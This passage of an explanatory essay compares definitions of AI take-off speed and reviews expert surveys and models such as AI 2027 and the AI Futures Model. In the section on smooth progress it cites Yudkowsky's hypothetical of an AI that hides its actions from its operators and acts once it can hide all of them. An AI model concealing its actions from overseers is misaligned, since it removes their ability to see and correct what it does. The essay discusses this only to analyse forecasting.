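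But a "slow" take-off in this sense can still be very quick. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the total reaches 200 when AI output also reaches 100, and 400 a year later, which is the first doubling within a year. Four years before the total reached 200, AI output was about 1, so the total grew by 98% over those four years. That is just short of doubling, so the take-off counts as fast. If human output grew by even 1% a year, the take-off would count as slow.

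If AI output grew tenfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling would start when AI output was only 12.5. The economy would have grown by about an eighth by then, and few people would have noticed much change in the statistics. In both examples, AI output grows at a constant rate.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that world output may not reflect the changes that matter. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads, and a laboratory that designs a vaccine in a day still has to wait for approval. Output might then stay on trend until some AI was powerful enough to get round these obstacles, and the test would give no warning. The researcher Tobias Baumann suggested tracking the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out. This avoids thresholds such as "human-level", but it also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

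### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

A measure based on what AI *could* do isn't affected by delays in adoption. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures the time from when AI could easily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2022, so the list of tasks doesn't change as the economy does.

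The length of the take-off depends on how much harder the last tasks are than the first. Davidson expresses this as a gap in effective compute, and his best guess is that training an AI to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much as training one to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would cross that gap in four years, or a hundredfold gap in two. AI that helps with research would shorten either period.

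The probability of a fast take-off also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research earlier than the rest of the economy. If he counts from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, his probability of a take-off under three years drops from about 50% to about 30%, though he expects the same events.

The period he measures ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, since an AI that can do every cognitive task has at least reached human level. Two forecasters using these different definitions could therefore both predict a three-year take-off and mean periods that don't overlap.

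### Years of progress in a year

Researchers at Forethought, including Davidson, often measure take-off speed by how many years of progress, at the earlier pace, AI would compress into a year or a few months, rather than by the time taken to reach a fixed endpoint. Davidson and Houlden, for example, use a threshold of more than three years of AI progress in one year.

This measure depends on what counts as a normal pace, and that has changed. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 after. A 42-point gain in one year would therefore equal seven years of progress at the older pace but three at the newer one. The measure also doesn't specify how capable AI would become, because three years of progress in one might take it far beyond human ability or leave it short, depending on where it began.

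Cotra applies the idea to physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. On Planned Obsolescence, she imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. She then compares three views of what follows:

- **Fast take-off:** AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days.
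- **Slow take-off:** The feedback also needs robots and factories, so it builds more gradually. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years.
- **No take-off:** Research speeds up modestly, or AI merely prevents it from slowing down.

She suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold the third view, even when they expect AGI soon. The views differ greatly in what they imply for the first country to build AGI. If a six-month lead in AI brings a lead of centuries in weapons technology, that country could probably impose its will on the others. If AI hardly speeds up research, its weapons technology would be only about six months ahead.

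### One history, three readings

An invented history shows how much the definitions can differ. World output starts at 100 in year 0.

| Year | Cognitive tasks AI could do by the end of the year | World output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 30% | 110 | 6% |
| 3 | 42% | 120 | 9% |
| 4 | 55% | 138 | 15% |
| 5 | 70% | 170 | 23% |
| 6 | 88% | 225 | 32% |
| 7 | 100% on 10 June, strong superintelligence on 15 June | 340 | 51% |
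| 8 | 100% | 750 | 121% |

This take-off lasts five days by Bostrom's definition, which makes it fast. It is slow by Christiano's definition, because output more than doubles between year 2 and year 6, before the first one-year doubling in year 8. It lasts about five and a half years by Davidson's measure, from the end of year 1 to June of year 7.

Small changes to the story alter some of these results. If regulations hold growth at 4% until year 7 and then fail, so that output doubles in year 8, Christiano's test gives a fast take-off, although AI's abilities develop as before. If a forecaster sets human level at 70% of tasks, the take-off by Bostrom's definition starts at the end of year 5 and lasts about a year and a half, which makes it moderate.

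### Smooth progress can be fast

Christiano expected progress to be smooth and to take longer, so "slow take-off" came to mean both. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth take-off need not take longer. It might even reach superintelligence at an earlier date, because useful early systems can help to build later ones.

Most forecasters call progress *continuous* if it roughly follows the path that past progress would suggest. AI Impacts measures a break from the trend in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by 2 points a year and one new system adds 20, that is a ten-year jump. Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because no spot is much higher than the spot a millimetre away, but is still very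 steep.

Christiano argues for continuity on the grounds that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually has almost as large an effect. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thinks the best counterargument comes from evolution, because humans are genetically similar to chimpanzees but have had a vastly greater effect on the world. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas developers will select AI for usefulness at every stage.

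Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will come first but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. For example, AlphaFold 2 was the first version of DeepMind's system accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators might do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them might act. A small, smooth gain in ability can therefore have an abrupt effect.

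Cotra's fast scenario combines the two patterns. AI's abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while physical technology would barely advance and then improve suddenly. Smooth progress inside a company could also look like a series of leaps from outside, depending on when the company releases new models. Ord warns that self-improvement could make the jump from one released model to the next much larger, and society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

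### Why there might not be a single take-off

A single take-off usually means a take-off by one system or in one general level of ability. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative he called *comprehensive AI services*. He expected developers to build many specialised systems, which together would cover most tasks before any single system could do them all. AI would still help to improve AI, but as part of a wider industry. Self-improvement would then be a matter of degree, ranging from everyone's work helping to improve each system to a single system improving only itself. On this view, a take-off need not begin with a particular machine passing human level.

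Today's models only partly fit Drexler's account. A single model can write software, do research in mathematics and draft reports, which makes AI less specialised than he expected. But companies run models in large groups with separate tools and roles, and people are still involved in improving them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) question both the size and the shape of the change. Genewein and colleagues cite their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, for the possibility that AGI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Neither technology doubled world output in even four years, so on Christiano's test this would be no take-off at all. Such effects could still accompany a steep rise in benchmark scores if businesses and governments were slow to use the new abilities.

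Genewein and colleagues lean towards a series of transformations. One of them, *Cognitive Industrialization*, would not require better AI. If computing keeps getting cheaper, work that only the most expensive systems can do today will become a commodity that nearly anyone can buy, much as factories made goods cheap and interchangeable. Tasks that still need people could slow this down by becoming bottlenecks, and so could contests such as cyber-defence, where both sides would keep paying for the strongest models. On Davidson's measure, cheaper AI would bring the world no nearer to the end of a take-off, because the share of tasks that AI could do would stay the same. On Christiano's, it could be a slow take-off if it raised output quickly enough.

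## How long do forecasters expect take-off to last?

Forecasts of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence range from a few months to several decades. Most respondents to an early survey thought superintelligence unlikely within two years of human-level AI but probable within 30. A forecaster who worked on a detailed recent model sees a 30% chance that take-off lasts less than a year, and a 40% chance that it lasts more than three years or never finishes. These forecasters used different start and end points. The wording of a question can also shift people's answers by more years than the take-off would last.

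### Thirty years, or a coin flip

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist one day, and to estimate how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after HLMI, and within 30 years.

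| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| **All** | **170** | **31%** | **10%** | **75%** |

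Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That conclusion depends heavily on respondents from the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the replies. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading figures in AI, and that people who work on AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence within 30 years at most a 50% chance. The 30-year estimates also varied widely across the whole sample, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

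Müller and Bostrom interpret the 10% that respondents gave to a take-off within two years as a low probability of a fast take-off. But Bostrom's book defines a take-off of two years as moderate and a fast one as taking days at most. The respondents' probability of a fast take-off in that sense must have been even lower.

### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts has run a series of larger surveys. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They also asked about HLMI but defined it more strictly, requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition dates from the first survey in the series, whose designers deliberately made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding (*When Will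 AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

A machine that meets the stricter definition already comes close to what Morris and colleagues call superintelligence. Measuring take-off from that point leaves out most of the period that Müller and Bostrom's respondents were estimating, so the two surveys could give very different take-off lengths even if events unfolded identically.

The 2023 survey also shows that small changes to a question can greatly change the forecast. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, this is nearly the same event as HLMI, yet the dates are almost 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question, which was about tasks, included the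 assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and only the respondents asked about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

The answers also differed in form. Half the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by a given year, and the other half named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability of arriving. The first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting the range of individual responses, which a single date doesn't show.

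The format of a question can have much larger effects. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

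The same critique concerns a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others known as LEAP. Its organisers had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030, but they had asked what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled that scenario. Someone can be certain that 23% of colleagues will choose an answer without thinking it has a 23% chance of being right. According to an update quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers have since changed the report to match the question.

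LEAP's more recent question about AGI has a similar form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for an AI that beats 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

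The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Someone who held both median views would give only a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so they would reach 50% between those years. These figures are for the start of a take-off, and someone could accept them all while expecting superintelligence a month or a century later.

### AI 2027's four milestones

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a story in which an American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) give the estimates behind the second half of the story. They assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and asked what would follow if nobody used more computing power for training.

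| Milestone | Median date | 80% interval | Speed of software research, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superhuman coder:** matches the company's best coder, but is faster and cheap enough to run in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | | 5 times |
| **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the same for the whole job of the best AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times |
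| **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times |
| **Artificial superintelligence:** is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times |

The median take-off therefore lasts about a year. It starts with a machine that is already superhuman at one job but may still be poor at others, whereas Müller and Bostrom start with a machine that does most jobs about as well as a typical person.

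For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then how much AI would speed them up. They thought people would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At 25 times that speed, the step would take nine months, and at 250 times, four weeks. Because research would speed up during the step, the time it takes falls between those two figures, and their median dates for the two milestones are four months apart.

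The first speed-up is only fivefold, although they expected superhuman coders to make coding about 100 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose them and interpret the results. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a superhuman researcher. Their median for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher was 0.3 years, while four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a combined median of 0.55 years.

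The last step is the least certain. The central estimate for people working without AI was 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Even with a two-thousandfold speed-up, a million years of work would take 500 years. This is why the interval for superintelligence extends past 2100, and why "about a year" is a poor summary of a forecast whose 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years.

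### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The group replaced this forecast in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the same equations throughout but divides progress into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This ends with an *automated coder*, which could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The original version dated it by extending METR's time horizons, with adjustments for slower growth in computing power and for the help that AI gives to research.
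2. **Automating research judgement.** The group calls this *research taste*, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can run AI software research without people.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, passing superintelligence on the way if the process doesn't fizzle out first.

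A machine counts as superintelligent here if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is at least twice their lead over the median professional. Suppose the median professional solves 10 problems a day and the best solves 20. If the lead is measured as a difference, superintelligence starts at 40 problems a day. If it is measured in doublings, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier definition of a superintelligent researcher, superintelligence starts at 80.

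Both thresholds are far lower than the one Chalmers set with his mouse comparison. The lead a machine needs over the best professionals also varies by field. It is small where they are barely ahead of the median and largest where the gap is widest.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote both models, ran the newer one with his own estimates of its inputs and then adjusted the results for things it left out.

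| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model's result | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

He expects a faster take-off than the model predicts, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks that a company with a vast AI workforce could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

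The length of the take-off depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly AI gets better at choosing which ones to test. The second rate depends on how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than typical researchers do, and on how quickly AI's judgement improves as effective compute grows. If AI's judgement improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no extra hardware. The group calls this a *taste-only singularity*.

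In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if only judgement improves. If the first doubling takes two months, ten doublings, which make research about a thousand times as fast, would take six and a half months at the old ratio and more than four years at the new one. The new ratio is uncertain. Doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Growth in computing power would also shorten the slow case.

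Take-offs in the model tend to be faster when they start sooner. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share with a sharper acceleration than in AI 2027 rises to 35%. Kokotajlo isn't convinced that later take-offs would be slower. If the automated coder comes late, companies will already have an enormous stock of computers, which he suspects could make the take-off extremely fast.

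### Dates that keep moving

The new model's forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was three to five years later than the old model's. Several newspapers then reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of doom. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that its members had never been confident of 2027, and that the articles had compared a most likely year with a median.

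They have a point about the scenario. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began to write. By publication that median had slipped to 2028. But the newspapers were right that the forecast had moved. The clarification includes a history of when each man thought AI would have an even chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

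| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the early figures are reconstructed from statements about other dates or related milestones. Even so, Lifland's median moved earlier by 29 years over a four-year period, then later by four years over nine months.

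In the next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo instead moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

A further update, in mid-2026, moved the dates slightly earlier and added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that this factor was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. On these estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

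The answer is sensitive to a number that nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project lists several estimates of the present speed-up. With the other two assumptions unchanged, they give these waits:

| Present speed-up | Basis | Months until a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 1.7 times | Researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI research labour | 24 |
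| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks was biased downwards | 44 |

The mid-2026 update also made the simulated take-off somewhat slower. The model now includes the training run that a company needs before it can benefit from better software, a kind of delay that Ord calls a generation time. Including it makes very fast take-offs less likely. Brendan, a third member of the team, went further and gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would put at least six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts.

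### What critics have said about the models

Critics' most basic complaint is that the models make guesses look like measurements. The group largely accepts this. It added a disclaimer to the 2025 take-off forecast about its heavy reliance on intuition, and it acknowledges that data support only some of the new model's inputs. But it argues that people who forecast without a model also rely on intuition and give others less to check. Anyone who doubts an input can change it on the group's website and see how the forecast changes. That is an advantage over publishing only a date, but it doesn't make the group's own dates any better supported.

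Some criticisms concerned plain errors. Critics of the AI 2027 timelines persuaded the group to drop an argument for faster-than-exponential growth and to concede that a graph it had publicised didn't show the model's typical path. The group later found more serious problems itself. The old timelines model didn't properly allow for research getting harder, left out the computing power that experiments need, and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it became a superhuman coder. Correcting how the model treated AI's help accounts for about two of the five years by which the date moved, and adding experiments accounts for another.

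The assumption that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially is harder to settle. The group argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. But Kokotajlo calculated in December 2025 that plain exponential growth would push back his forecast for an automated coder by five years, to 2034, or only to 2030 if horizons kept doubling every four months. The data did not rule out either curve. The newer methods depend less on this choice, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave similar dates. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

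Since mid-2026 the forecasts have also been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude government intervention. That makes them more useful for judging what a policy of slowing down would change, but they are no longer predictions of when superintelligence will arrive.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's dates imply a much longer transition than either model's median. Since 1999 he has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he puts the Singularity 16 years later, in 2045. The 2029 prediction looks far less eccentric in late 2026 than it did in 1999, since AI can already do some research mathematics and week-long software tasks, though the models that do so still misread simple pictures. Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, that would lend little support to the 2045 date, which depends on a separate guess about the computing needed.

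Some earlier forecasts have already failed. Good's predicted ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then revised the date to 2040. Two other forecasters' dates have not yet passed. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, and Legg has since 2001 given human-level AI an even chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg did well compared with what their contemporaries would have said. In a poll at a 2006 conference, for example, 41% of respondents said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

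In recent forecasts, experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, most strikingly in mathematics. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected in 2023 that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals. It did so within three, for example when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Among LEAP's experts, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of these, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

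The pattern extends to coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems would be 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed, though the problems change and later sets may be harder. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

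People who expected fast progress have a mixed record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the date could mistake it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Some of the scenario's political predictions had failed, including one that China would have merged its AI projects into a national effort by then.

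A larger test comes from 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI, in the strict sense of the AI Impacts surveys, by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with the results:

| Measure | Start of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
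| Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters came close on most benchmarks, underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, and the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark scores therefore does little to help readers decide which group to believe about the 2030s. As Epoch AI notes, people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about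 how much can be learned from those scores.
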